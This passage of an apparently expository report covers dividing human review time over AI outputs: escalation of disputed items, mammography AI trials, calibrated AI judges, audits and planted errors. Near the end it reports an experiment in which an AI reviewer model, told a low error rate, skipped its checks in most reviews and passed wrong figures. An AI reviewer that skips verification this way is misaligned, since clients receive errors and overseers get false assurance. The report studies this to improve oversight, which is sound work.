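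Step 3 also corrects for overconfidence. If reviewers who say they are 95% sure are right only 80% of the time, the software uses 80%.

None of these studies tested the whole procedure on reviewers, and frequent questions would interrupt reviewers' work. In a simpler version, the reviewer is asked only once, after 30 seconds, to click "settled", "making progress" or "stuck", and gets more time only after clicking "making progress".

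### Why reviewers should settle for less as time passes

When nobody knows in advance how hard an item is, it can make sense to accept weaker evidence after three minutes than after one, because the time already spent is a clue to the item's difficulty. An item with no clear answer after a minute of searching may only need a little longer, but if there is still none after five minutes, more searching probably won't settle it.

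Suppose half the items in a class are clear (d = 1) and half are hopeless (d = 0), and the two kinds look the same. A reviewer works without AI advice. After t minutes, her evidence favors one answer by x, measured in units of σ. The odds that the item is clear are then

e^(−t/2) × cosh(x), where cosh(x) = (e^x + e^(−x))/2

The first factor shrinks as time passes, and the second grows with the size of the lead. If the lead is 0.5 after one minute, the item has a 41% chance of being clear, and another minute adds 5.6 percentage points of accuracy on average. If the lead is 0.5 after four minutes, the chance is 13% and another minute adds only 1.8 points. If a minute spent on other items would add 2 points, as in the 100-item example, the reviewer should continue in the first case and stop in the second.

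The table shows when she should stop if she looks one minute ahead each time.

| Minutes spent | Lead at which to stop | Chance that the leading answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 62% |
| 4 | 0.44 | 53% |
| 5.6 | 0 | 50% |

The reviewer should stop after 5.6 minutes, whatever she has found. If she knew that every item was clear, she would instead continue until the chance reached just over 90%, however long that took.

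Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, prove a more general result for a person who loses a fixed amount of value for each second she spends and doesn't know how large the difference between two options is. The lead in evidence she should require before choosing shrinks towards zero, eventually in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time spent so far. Her quick answers are therefore right more often than her slow ones. A reviewer whose log shows this pattern may be stopping at exactly the right times.

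The required lead can also rise over time. In *Time-varying decision boundaries*, Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017) computed the best policy for someone who sees a series of "up" or "down" signals and must say which way a price is moving. When half the prices were impossible to judge, the required lead fell from four signals to zero. When the mix contained only very easy and moderately hard prices, it rose from four to six, because each signal reveals less about a moderately hard item, which therefore needs a larger lead. Even in that mix, the person should accept a lower chance of being right as time passes. Reviewers should therefore require less confidence the longer they spend on an item, though they may still need to collect more evidence to reach it.

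*Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* explains that the best policy for items known to be almost impossible is to guess immediately. An adaptive deadline is most useful for classes of items that mix these with solvable ones.

Malhotra and colleagues also show that when items differ in difficulty, a prior belief, such as the AI's answer, should count for more the longer a person has looked without success. In one of their examples, a person who began 70% sure that a price was rising should eventually say that it is, even if the signals leaned slightly the other way. A weak hunch is therefore not enough reason for a stuck reviewer to overrule the AI. If she cannot escalate the item, she should usually submit the AI's answer.

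## Sending disputed items to a second, slower review

A stuck reviewer can pass an item on only if someone has set aside time for a second review. The procedure has four parts: a fast first judgment, a trigger that sends some items on, a slower second judgment, and a rule for deciding which answer to use. The trigger can be an adaptive deadline, but disagreement between two answers is simpler.

For *OMIBench* (2026), a test of AI models on olympiad problems with several images, an auditor checked each annotator's work. If the two gave opposite verdicts on a solution, or ratings at least 2 points apart, the example went automatically to a senior expert. The expert could keep the original annotation, adopt the auditor's version or write a new one, and that decision was final.

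### One thousand items, two opinions

Suppose an AI has answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a reviewer spends one minute on each without seeing its answers. The AI is right on 900 and the reviewer on 800. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 740 | 160 |
| AI wrong | 60 | 40 |

The AI and the first reviewer disagree on 220 items. A second reviewer spends four minutes on each of these and decides 85% of them correctly, regardless of whether the AI or the first reviewer was right. She corrects 51 of the AI's mistakes and overturns 24 of its right answers, a net gain of 27. The first pass takes 1,000 minutes and the second 880, so each extra right answer takes about 70 minutes of human time.

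| Who prevails in a dispute | Right answers | Reviewer minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 900 | 0 |
| The first reviewer | 800 | 1,000 |
| A second reviewer who is right on 85% of disputes | 927 | 1,880 |
| A second reviewer who is never wrong | 960 | 1,880 |

The AI is right in 160 of the 220 disputes, or 73%. A second reviewer who decides fewer than 73% of disputes correctly makes the results worse than the AI's answers alone, even if she is much better than the first reviewer. The team has to measure her accuracy on disputed items, since her accuracy on ordinary ones may be higher.

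Even a perfect second reviewer gets only 960 right, because the first reviewer and the AI agree on 40 wrong answers and nobody looks at those again. Let B be the share of items on which both give the same wrong answer, D the share they dispute, and s the second reviewer's accuracy on disputes. Then

final accuracy = 1 − B − D(1 − s)

which can never exceed 1 − B. B depends on how far the two make the same mistakes. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂ and the correlation between their mistakes is φ, then for yes-or-no questions

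B = e₁e₂ + φ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

In the example, φ is 0.17. If the mistakes were unrelated, B would be 2% and the ceiling 98%. To save time, the team could replace the first reviewer with a second AI model that is also right 80% of the time. If the two models' mistakes have a correlation of 0.43, the average for models from different companies in the earlier test on financial documents, B is 7.2% and the ceiling is 92.8%. That is about what the human first reviewer and a fallible second reviewer achieved together.

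Showing the reviewer the AI's answer first can also lower the ceiling. If she accepts half of the 60 AI mistakes she would have caught alone, the shared mistakes rise from 40 to 70 and the ceiling drops to 93%. The number of disputes also falls, which a manager could mistake for an improvement.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the two sides can give different wrong answers, and their disagreement sends the item to the second review. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) describes a recheck of 46 records on which at least one of two AI models disagreed with the human labels. The human annotators had made a good share of the mistakes, and in a few cases neither side had given the right answer. A second reviewer should therefore be free to reject both answers. The researchers did not recheck the records on which the models and the annotators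 agreed, and guessed that shared mistakes were very rare. In the example above, only 5% of the agreed answers are wrong, but they make up more than half of the 73 mistakes that remain.

### What each trigger catches

Breast screening is the best-measured case of escalation. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Difficult cases often go to a joint meeting to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

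Comparing two reviewers' answers catches lapses of attention and differences in judgment, but it misses whatever both overlook and requires a second human reading of every item. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about 2,300 extra readings.

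A second opinion from an AI is much cheaper than one from a human reviewer. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study compared flags from radiologists and AI on the same women. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's results. A high AI score could send a scan to the consensus discussion described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the outcomes for the 5,480 flagged scans. The last column here is the product of the two before it.

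| Who flagged the scan | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI alone | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The radiologists found twice as many cancers among women whose scans only the AI had flagged as among women whose scans only one radiologist had flagged, though they recalled a third as many women from the AI group. The researchers suspect that the radiologists trusted a colleague's flag more than the AI's and so missed cancers. The figures don't prove this, because the 22% cancer rate applies only to the roughly 5% of AI flags that the radiologists found most convincing, and the rate among the other 95% may be far lower. Follow-up of the women they did not recall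 will show how many cancers they missed.

Low confidence on either side can also trigger a second review. This can catch some items on which both sides agree, but it misses mistakes made with confidence. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a scheme, tested on 41,469 examinations, in which the AI decides alone when it is confident and two radiologists read the rest.

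In the example with 1,000 items, suppose the AI has low confidence on 80 of the agreed answers, and 15 of those 80 are wrong. Sending all 80 to a second reviewer raises the highest possible accuracy from 96% to 97.5%. But a second reviewer with 85% accuracy would correct about 13 of the wrong answers and change about 10 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 3 for 320 minutes of work. That is one right answer gained per 107 minutes, compared with one per 33 minutes for the disputed items. The second reviewer would do better if she overturned an agreed answer only when she found specific evidence against it.

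The disagreement can also come from two AI models. For *AudioProcessBench* (2026), two models marked the errors in step-by-step reasoning about audio, and the researchers sorted the results by how much the models agreed. In an audit of the group with full agreement, two people working independently agreed with each other on over 95% of error positions. The researchers took this as a sign that agreement between the models is reliable. The audit suggests that the items were clear, but it does not directly measure how often the models were right.

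### The German nationwide study

In the German mammography screening programme, two radiologists read each examination independently. If either finds it suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when 12 screening sites added AI to this procedure. The study, known as PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023.

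The AI labelled the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious ones, it had a "safety net" that showed nothing while the radiologist read the images. If she judged them unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious region marked, and she had to accept or reject the suggestion. The remaining examinations got no label. The table covers the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI software.

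| AI category | Share of examinations | Median reading time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 59.4% | 16 seconds | 8,032 consensus conferences, 1,905 recalls, 20 cancers |
| Unclassified | 39.1% | 30 seconds | Not reported separately |
| Safety net | 1.5% | 99 seconds | 2,233 alerts shown, 1,077 accepted, 541 recalls, 204 cancers |

Human–AI disagreement was a far better trigger for review when the AI flagged the examination than when the radiologist did. About one in five conferences led to a cancer diagnosis when radiologists had accepted a safety-net alert, compared with about one in 400 when they had referred an examination the AI labelled normal.

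At the median of 99 seconds each, the alerts shown would have taken about 61 hours in total, or 18 minutes per cancer. The true figure is probably higher, because a few long readings pull the average above the median and the conferences also took time. Some of the 204 cancers might have been found without the alerts, because the other radiologist could have flagged the same scan, although Eisemann and colleagues write that they would otherwise have gone undetected. No one yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were cancers.

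After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Consensus conferences were about equally common in the two groups, at 112.7 and 111.1 per 1,000, so the alerts did not noticeably increase the number of cases sent for second review.

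Many of the extra cancers detected were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and might never cause harm. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Some of the extra diagnoses may therefore lead to unnecessary treatment.

The researchers also simulated a programme in which nobody reads the normal-labelled examinations. Detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls were 15.0% lower and consensus conferences 19.4% lower. Radiologists would have 56.7% fewer examinations to read but would save only about 43% of reading time, because they already read normal-labelled examinations faster (an average of 39 seconds with AI, compared with 67 for the others). The simulation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans just as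 well if they no longer read the easy ones.

The weakest point of PRAIM is that the radiologists chose when to use the AI, and they could see the "normal" label in the worklist before choosing. Some read the normal-labelled examinations with the AI software, then switched to their old software for the rest for practical reasons, such as a zoom function that the AI software lacked at first. As a result, the examinations read without AI contained more cancers to begin with, and the researchers had to abandon their original analysis plan.

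The researchers corrected for this by giving the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, given the pair of radiologists and the AI's label. The correction matters a lot because the raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, an increase of only about 8%. Its direction is plausible, and a check with a sham intervention found almost no effect (0.8%), though with a margin of about 11 points either way. The reading times are also weak evidence, because the researchers could measure them only with the AI software and cannot show how long the same scans would have taken without it.

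### One reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided selection bias by randomly assigning women to screening with AI or to a control group, where every examination was read twice without AI. In the AI group, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI score alone therefore determined which examinations got a second reading, before any radiologist had looked at them.

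Lång and colleagues report that for the first 80,033 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without, a reduction of 44.3%. José Daniel Sánchez's 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, summarizes the later results for the full trial of nearly 106,000 women, in which detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and readings fell by 44.2%.

Detecting more cancers is a doubtful benefit if the extra ones are harmless and the dangerous ones are still missed. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the interval cancer results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

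| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), but the result met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. The higher sensitivity is statistically significant. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm).

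MASAI is strong evidence that a team can remove the second reader from most items without losing accuracy, if the AI is good at ranking them. It is weaker evidence about the trigger for a second reading, because radiologists in the AI group also saw the risk scores and, for scores of 8 to 10, marks on suspicious areas after a first look without them. They also had instructions to recall the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Any of these may have produced the extra detection. The trial also measured the number of readings rather than the time they took, and all 16 radiologists worked at one centre.

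*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* shows that a risk score can miss many interval cancers. In Norwegian data, the version of the AI used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers but only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but left the second almost unchanged, at 44.5%. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since only about 20–30% of interval cancers in the retrospective studies that Lång and colleagues cite had shown highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

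### AI judges that pass comparisons on

AI developers often have a model judge which of two answers to the same request is better. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) accept the model's judgment only when it is confident, and guarantee how often the accepted judgments will agree with people's. If a cheap model is not confident enough, a stronger one judges the comparison. If no model is confident enough, the comparison gets no verdict, and a person can decide it.

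The guarantee comes from a calibration sample of about 500 comparisons with known human verdicts. Software starts with a very high confidence threshold and counts how often the judge disagrees with the human verdicts on comparisons above that threshold. It then computes an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, allowing for sampling error, and lowers the threshold until that limit reaches the highest rate the team will accept.

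Suppose the judge may disagree with people on at most 10% of comparisons, and this must hold with 90% certainty. If 100 sample comparisons lie above the threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 5, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 9.1%, so the threshold passes. With 6 disagreements, the limit is just over 10% and the threshold fails.

Jung and colleagues set a target of 85% agreement on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Their chain of three models decided 63.2% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The strongest model, GPT-4, made only 17.5% of the decisions.

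*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets the judge decide more comparisons by using a weaker guarantee. The judge sees each pair in both orders, because models tend to favor an answer for its position, and SCOPE averages the two probabilities. With a 10% tolerance, each accepted verdict in the calibration sample counts −0.1 if right and +0.9 if wrong, and the total must be −1 or less. That permits 9 mistakes in 100 accepted verdicts, where Jung and colleagues' method permits 5. SCOPE can permit more because it keeps the error rate below 10% only on average over the calibration samples a team might have drawn, so a team with an unlucky sample may exceed that rate.

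At that tolerance, Llama-3.1-70B, the largest judge tested, decided 93.5% of comparisons in one test set and 58.3% of those from Chatbot Arena. For every 1,000 comparisons like those from Chatbot Arena, people would have to decide 417, which would take about 28 hours at four minutes each. With a 5% tolerance, the same judge decided only 7.2% of comparisons in a third test set.

Both guarantees depend on new items coming from the same source as the calibration sample. Suppose the judge's accepted verdicts are wrong 4% of the time on chat and 20% on computer code. If 70% of accepted verdicts in the sample concern chat, the overall error rate is 8.8%, within the tolerance. If only 40% concern chat in a later batch, the rate rises to 13.6%. Jung and colleagues tested one such change by calibrating the judge on some chatbots' answers and then using it on others'. It still met its targets over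 90% of the time, which is some evidence that the guarantees carry over to new chatbots, but not that they carry over to new kinds of task.

Badshah and colleagues also left out ties, which the judge would face in practice, and their method needs token probabilities, which some companies no longer provide. A judge can also agree with people and still be wrong. *CS-WCP* (2026), which deals with judges whose mix of incoming items changes, warns that a related type of statistical guarantee does not show that a judge is accurate or unbiased.

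Jung and colleagues' method also assumes that the judge agrees with people more often when it is more confident. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that this assumption often fails when the judge must choose among many answers. They compared pairs of confidence thresholds for a model that was choosing the best summary. The higher threshold had lower agreement in 14% of pairs when there were 5 candidates and in 34% when there were 20. A rate of 50% would mean that confidence did not predict agreement.

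To address this, the researchers have the judge first make a shortlist that contains people's favorite with a set probability, such as 90%, and then choose from it only when one answer is clearly ahead. If that choice is right 95% of the time when the favorite is on the list, the combined guarantee is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. This figure also depends on the shortlist being at least as reliable on items where the judge is confident as it is overall. The researchers support this assumption with experiments but have not proved it.

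In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an AI judge that is uncertain about a factual claim first searches the web and flags the claim for human review only if it is still uncertain.

Comparisons that AI judges decline to decide are often hard for people too. When Jung and colleagues collected several human verdicts per comparison, an average of 90% of annotators agreed with the majority where the judge had decided, and 82% where it had declined. Giving one second reviewer more time may not settle such items, and a team may need several reviewers or clearer instructions.

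### What the second reviewer sees

Teams differ on whether to show the second reviewer the earlier verdicts. In MASAI the second radiologist saw the first one's assessment, as is usual in that region, and the senior expert for *OMIBench* saw the full history of each annotation. Showing the verdicts saves time, because the reviewer can go straight to the point in dispute. But the reviewer may defer to a more senior colleague, or discount an answer because it came from an AI, as the ScreenTrustCAD radiologists may have done.

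*QuanReview* (2026) describes a tool for reconciling labels that people and an AI attach to passages of text. The reviewer sees both versions side by side, under neutral names and in random order, so she knows what is in dispute but not which version came from the AI. Reviewers combined parts of the two versions in 82.7% of the 3,150 outcomes they decided. If they had been required to choose one version, they would have had to keep a mistake in most of these cases. They did not review another 971 records because the two versions already agreed.

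Hiding which answer is the AI's has a drawback when one side is usually right, because the second reviewer cannot take that into account. In the example with 1,000 items, the AI is right in 73% of disputes. A team can compare showing the source with hiding it by randomly assigning disputed items to each display.

The choices open to second reviewers matter too. In a British study of 50,000 women, an AI replaced the second reader and 22 readers arbitrated the disputed cases (abstract reproduced by France's cancer agency, the Institut national du cancer, 2026). The arbitrators removed many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women who were diagnosed with cancer before or at their next screening. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* reports that the AI flagged 25% of interval cancers in a companion study.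 Some of that advantage is lost if second reviewers reject the flags. Letting them order a further test or an earlier follow-up might preserve more of it than limiting them to recall or dismissal.

### Reserving time and keeping the queue short

The team should reserve time for second reviews before the first pass begins. In the example, 220 disputes at four minutes each take 880 minutes, nearly half of the total. By chance alone, the number of disputes in a batch like this would usually be between about 195 and 245. Reserving 980 minutes, enough for 245 disputes, is therefore safer, though a batch with harder items could need more.

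Replacing a human reader with an AI may lengthen the queue. In the British research, a third expert had to settle disputes more often between the AI and a radiologist than between two radiologists, according to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (2026). Suppose an AI saves one 30-second reading on each of 1,000 scans, or about 8 hours in all, but adds 60 disputes that three people discuss for two minutes each. The extra discussions take 6 hours, and most of the saving is gone. (These figures are invented.)

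When someone is waiting for each answer, the queue can become a problem well before the second reviewer runs out of time. If disputes arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as

wait = S × ρ/(1 − ρ)

where S is the average review time and ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that the disputes take up. The table is for one second reviewer who needs four minutes per item and can therefore handle 15 an hour.

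| Disputes per hour | Share of reviewer's time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 60% | 6 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 16 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 56 minutes |
| 16 | Over 100% | Keeps growing |

A long queue harms accuracy if second reviewers hurry, as patent examiners did when they had fewer hours per application. Suppose the disputes double from 220 to 440, the AI is still right in 73% of them, and the team still has only 880 minutes to review them. On the simple curve Φ(d√t), a reviewer who is right 85% of the time after four minutes is right 77% of the time after two. Spending two minutes on each of the 440 items produces about 338 right answers. Spending four minutes on each of 220 items and accepting the AI's answer on the rest produces 347, even if the team picks the 220 at random. The team can do better by picking the items with the highest stakes or the lowest AI confidence.

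## Checking that the time went to the right items

A team relies on estimates to divide reviewers' time, set time limits and reserve hours for second reviews. The table lists five checks that can test those estimates, in the order a team would run them.

| Check | Number to compute | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Full-length review of a random sample of fast-tracked items | Share of the AI's answers that are wrong | A higher share than the split assumed |
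| Planted errors with known answers | Share that reviewers catch | A low or falling share, or more false alarms |
| Calibration by confidence band | Stated confidence minus the share of right answers | A gap too large to be chance |
| Time against mistakes found | Net corrections per reviewer hour, by class | Many hours and few corrections |
| A few items kept on an even split | Difference in final accuracy | The even split does as well or better |

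### Auditing the fast-tracked items

Fast-tracked items come first because no reviewer will otherwise notice their mistakes. Software draws a random sample, and auditors give each item a full-length review without seeing the AI's answer or its confidence. Suppose the split assumed that the AI is wrong on 5% of these items. A sample of 60 should then contain about three mistakes, and seven or more would turn up by chance only 3% of the time. A team that finds seven should recompute the split. (In the 100-item example, an even split was better once the AI was right on fewer than 82% of the confident items.)

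Claiming that a class needs no review at all takes more evidence. If the AI is wrong on a share q of the items, the chance that n randomly chosen answers are all right is (1 − q)^n. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below q, the team needs enough clean audits to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small. The exact answer is 299 audits for q = 1% and 59 for q = 5%. At 97 seconds each, the mean in the *AgentHop* audit, the work takes about 8 hours for q = 1% and 1.6 hours for q = 5%.

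Every one of those audits has to be clean. A sample with one mistake must contain 473 items to support the 1% claim, or 93 to support the 5% claim. The team should choose its sample size before it starts. To pass reliably, a class needs an error rate well below the limit. If the true error rate is 0.5%, 299 audits will turn up at least one mistake 78% of the time. If auditors catch only 80% of mistakes, the 1% claim takes about 375 clean audits.

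*Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* reports that an AI gave its two lowest risk scores to 1,829 breast screening examinations, none of which showed a cancer. By the 3/q rule, the true cancer rate in that group could still be as high as 1.6 per 1,000. Raising the cut-off to a score of 5 would have covered 53% of all examinations and missed seven cancers, or 1.4 per 1,000 examinations covered. The 1,829 results therefore do not establish that examinations with the two lowest scores have a lower cancer rate than the wider group.

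A team that audits many classes of items and fast-tracks those where the AI has the best record will overestimate the AI's accuracy on them. In *Counting the Bandages*, Solomon Lijo simulated 200 tasks on which an AI was right exactly 80% of the time, with ten audits each. By luck, 37.5% of the tasks had at least nine right answers out of ten, and the AI appeared 93% accurate on them. The team can avoid this error by using half of the audits to choose the classes and the other half to estimate their error rates.

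### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Even when reviewers spend the full time on an item, they may miss a larger share of errors if errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and usually study it by asking people to find a target among similar objects, such as a T among Ls.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists at work miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening. Only about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed at the hospital. The two settings differed in other ways,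 but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful at the hospital, where they thought all the cases were real patients.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to say that nothing was there, a shift in response bias of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change, and professionals did not reliably differ from novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true shift may be smaller than this estimate. The shift was larger when people were told after every answer whether they were right, perhaps because most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find.

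Inattention may explain much of why people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a target that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, and asked them after one in four displays whether their minds had been on the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the misses that rarity would otherwise have explained, though the researchers think rarity also has some direct effect. People whose minds had wandered took slightly longer to decide correctly that a display had no target, so a long logged time can also mean that the reviewer was distracted.

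These were visual searches, which differ from checking a sentence against a source. If the effect also applies to such checking, reviewers will miss a larger share of an AI's mistakes as the AI improves and makes fewer of them. Sending reviewers mainly low-confidence items may counteract this, because they would then see mistakes more often.

### Planted errors

A planted error is an item with a known mistake that the team mixes into ordinary work. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is an estimate of the share of real mistakes they catch. Evans and colleagues' method is a good model. They gave the planted cases fictitious names and records, inserted them slowly, and told radiologists that a case was planted only when they tried to enter a final abnormal report. With 50 planted errors, a catch rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so a small drop from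 one month to the next means little.

The share of planted errors that reviewers catch depends strongly on the mix of errors planted. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer caught 89% of the wrong figures copied from another company, which left a visible duplicate in the draft, but only 44–67% of the other kinds of error. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports that AI systems checking research papers with 100 planted errors all struggled with omissions, and cautions that nobody knows how well planted errors represent natural ones. People can miss misstatements as well as omissions. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients in an earlier study caught only a quarter to a third of each.

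Ghanem proposes a ratio that can show whether the planted errors are too easy. It divides the checker's miss rate on the AI's own mistakes by the miss rate on independently planted errors. If a checker missed 30% of the planted errors, and later audits show that the same checker missed 60% of the AI's mistakes, the ratio is 2, and the planted errors make the review look much better than it is.

Planted errors might also make reviewers more alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, ran four experiments in which students searched for rare letters, with and without extra displays that always contained a target. In the last two, the extra displays raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6% and from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no detectable increase in false alarms. But in an experiment with two kinds of target, students did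 not get better at finding a kind that the researchers never planted. Planted displays still helped when students weren't told the answer after each one, but only with the kind of target that was planted frequently. Airports similarly project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, but the data on screeners' performance are classified.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared one reader who saw many planted targets with two readers who saw none. Planted targets raised both hits and false alarms in the more realistic experiment, and neither experiment produced convincing evidence of better discrimination. In the first experiment, people also took 22.8 seconds to decide that a target was absent, up from 13.5, so the planted targets took time to review and also slowed decisions on items without a target. *Individual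 differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempted remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms.

The number of errors a team should plant therefore depends on their purpose. It should plant few if it wants to measure the catch rate, because frequent errors lead reviewers to catch more than they normally would, but it has to plant many to keep reviewers alert. Becker and colleagues' last three experiments had one planted display for every three real ones. At that ratio, reviewing 1,000 items at 54 seconds each would take another five hours. Changing the order of work may take less time than planting many errors. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people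 missed fewer rare cancers, without raising more false alarms, if they searched each image before seeing the computer's marks.

### Calibration by confidence band

The audits can also show whether the AI is still well calibrated in each band of stated confidence, such as 60–69% or 90–99%. If the AI states 95% confidence but is right on only 51 of 60 audited items (85%), the 10-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

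The right answers must come from auditors who haven't seen the AI's verdict. Suppose the AI states 95% confidence but is right on only 85% of items, and reviewers accept two-thirds of its mistakes. If the team treats the reviewers' final answers as correct, the AI will appear to be right 95% of the time, matching its stated confidence, and the check will miss its overconfidence.

### Time against mistakes found

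For each class, the team counts the mistakes that reviewers corrected, subtracts the right answers they changed to wrong ones, and divides by the hours they spent. Suppose reviewers spend ten hours on summaries of court rulings for a net gain of 40 right answers, and five hours on film trivia for a net gain of two. The summaries gained 4 right answers per hour and the trivia gained 0.4. The trivia probably got too much time, but these are averages, and the gain from one more hour could be different, so the team should confirm this with a small timing trial.

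The team should also compare how often reviewers overrule the AI with how often audits find it wrong. Ghanem points out that someone who never overrules an AI with a measurable error rate is not reviewing, whatever the official procedure is.

Reviewers who have stopped checking can look efficient in a time log because they work fast. Lijo tested this in October 2026 with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked one-page briefs that another model had drafted, each with nine figures about three companies. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Under the prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each wrong figure that reached the client counted as 10 hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes, and was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contained an error.

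In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts were faulty. When Lijo told the reviewer model the true rate, it made at least one lookup in all 40 reviews and let no errors through. When he told it that only 3% were faulty, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs. By the prompt's time estimates, the model saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later work. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the model called the 3% figure unverified but still made no lookups.

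The reviewer was an AI model with its costs written into the prompt, and at a stated error rate of 3%, those costs implied that it should skip the check. The experiment shows that a false error rate can mislead a checker that reasons sensibly from it, which matters directly to teams that use AI reviewers. It does not show that people would react the same way, since they rarely work from explicit costs and may keep checking out of habit or stop out of boredom. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers spent less time on a statement when the AI was confident, but that is a much milder response than switching between checking everything and checking nothing. The experiment with the AI reviewer was also small, with one reviewer model and only planted errors.

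Lijo's mathematical model of a human checker suggests that too much trust does more harm than too little. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error that is there. A person who thinks the AI's error rate is m times lower than it really is loses

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per draft, counting the later work of fixing missed errors. With κ = 5 minutes, overrating the AI tenfold loses 33.5 minutes, though the person appears to save about 12. Underrating it tenfold (m = 0.1) loses only 7. The formula assumes that people search steadily and that the error rate is high enough for both the misinformed person and a well-informed one to check something.

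### Keeping some items on an even split

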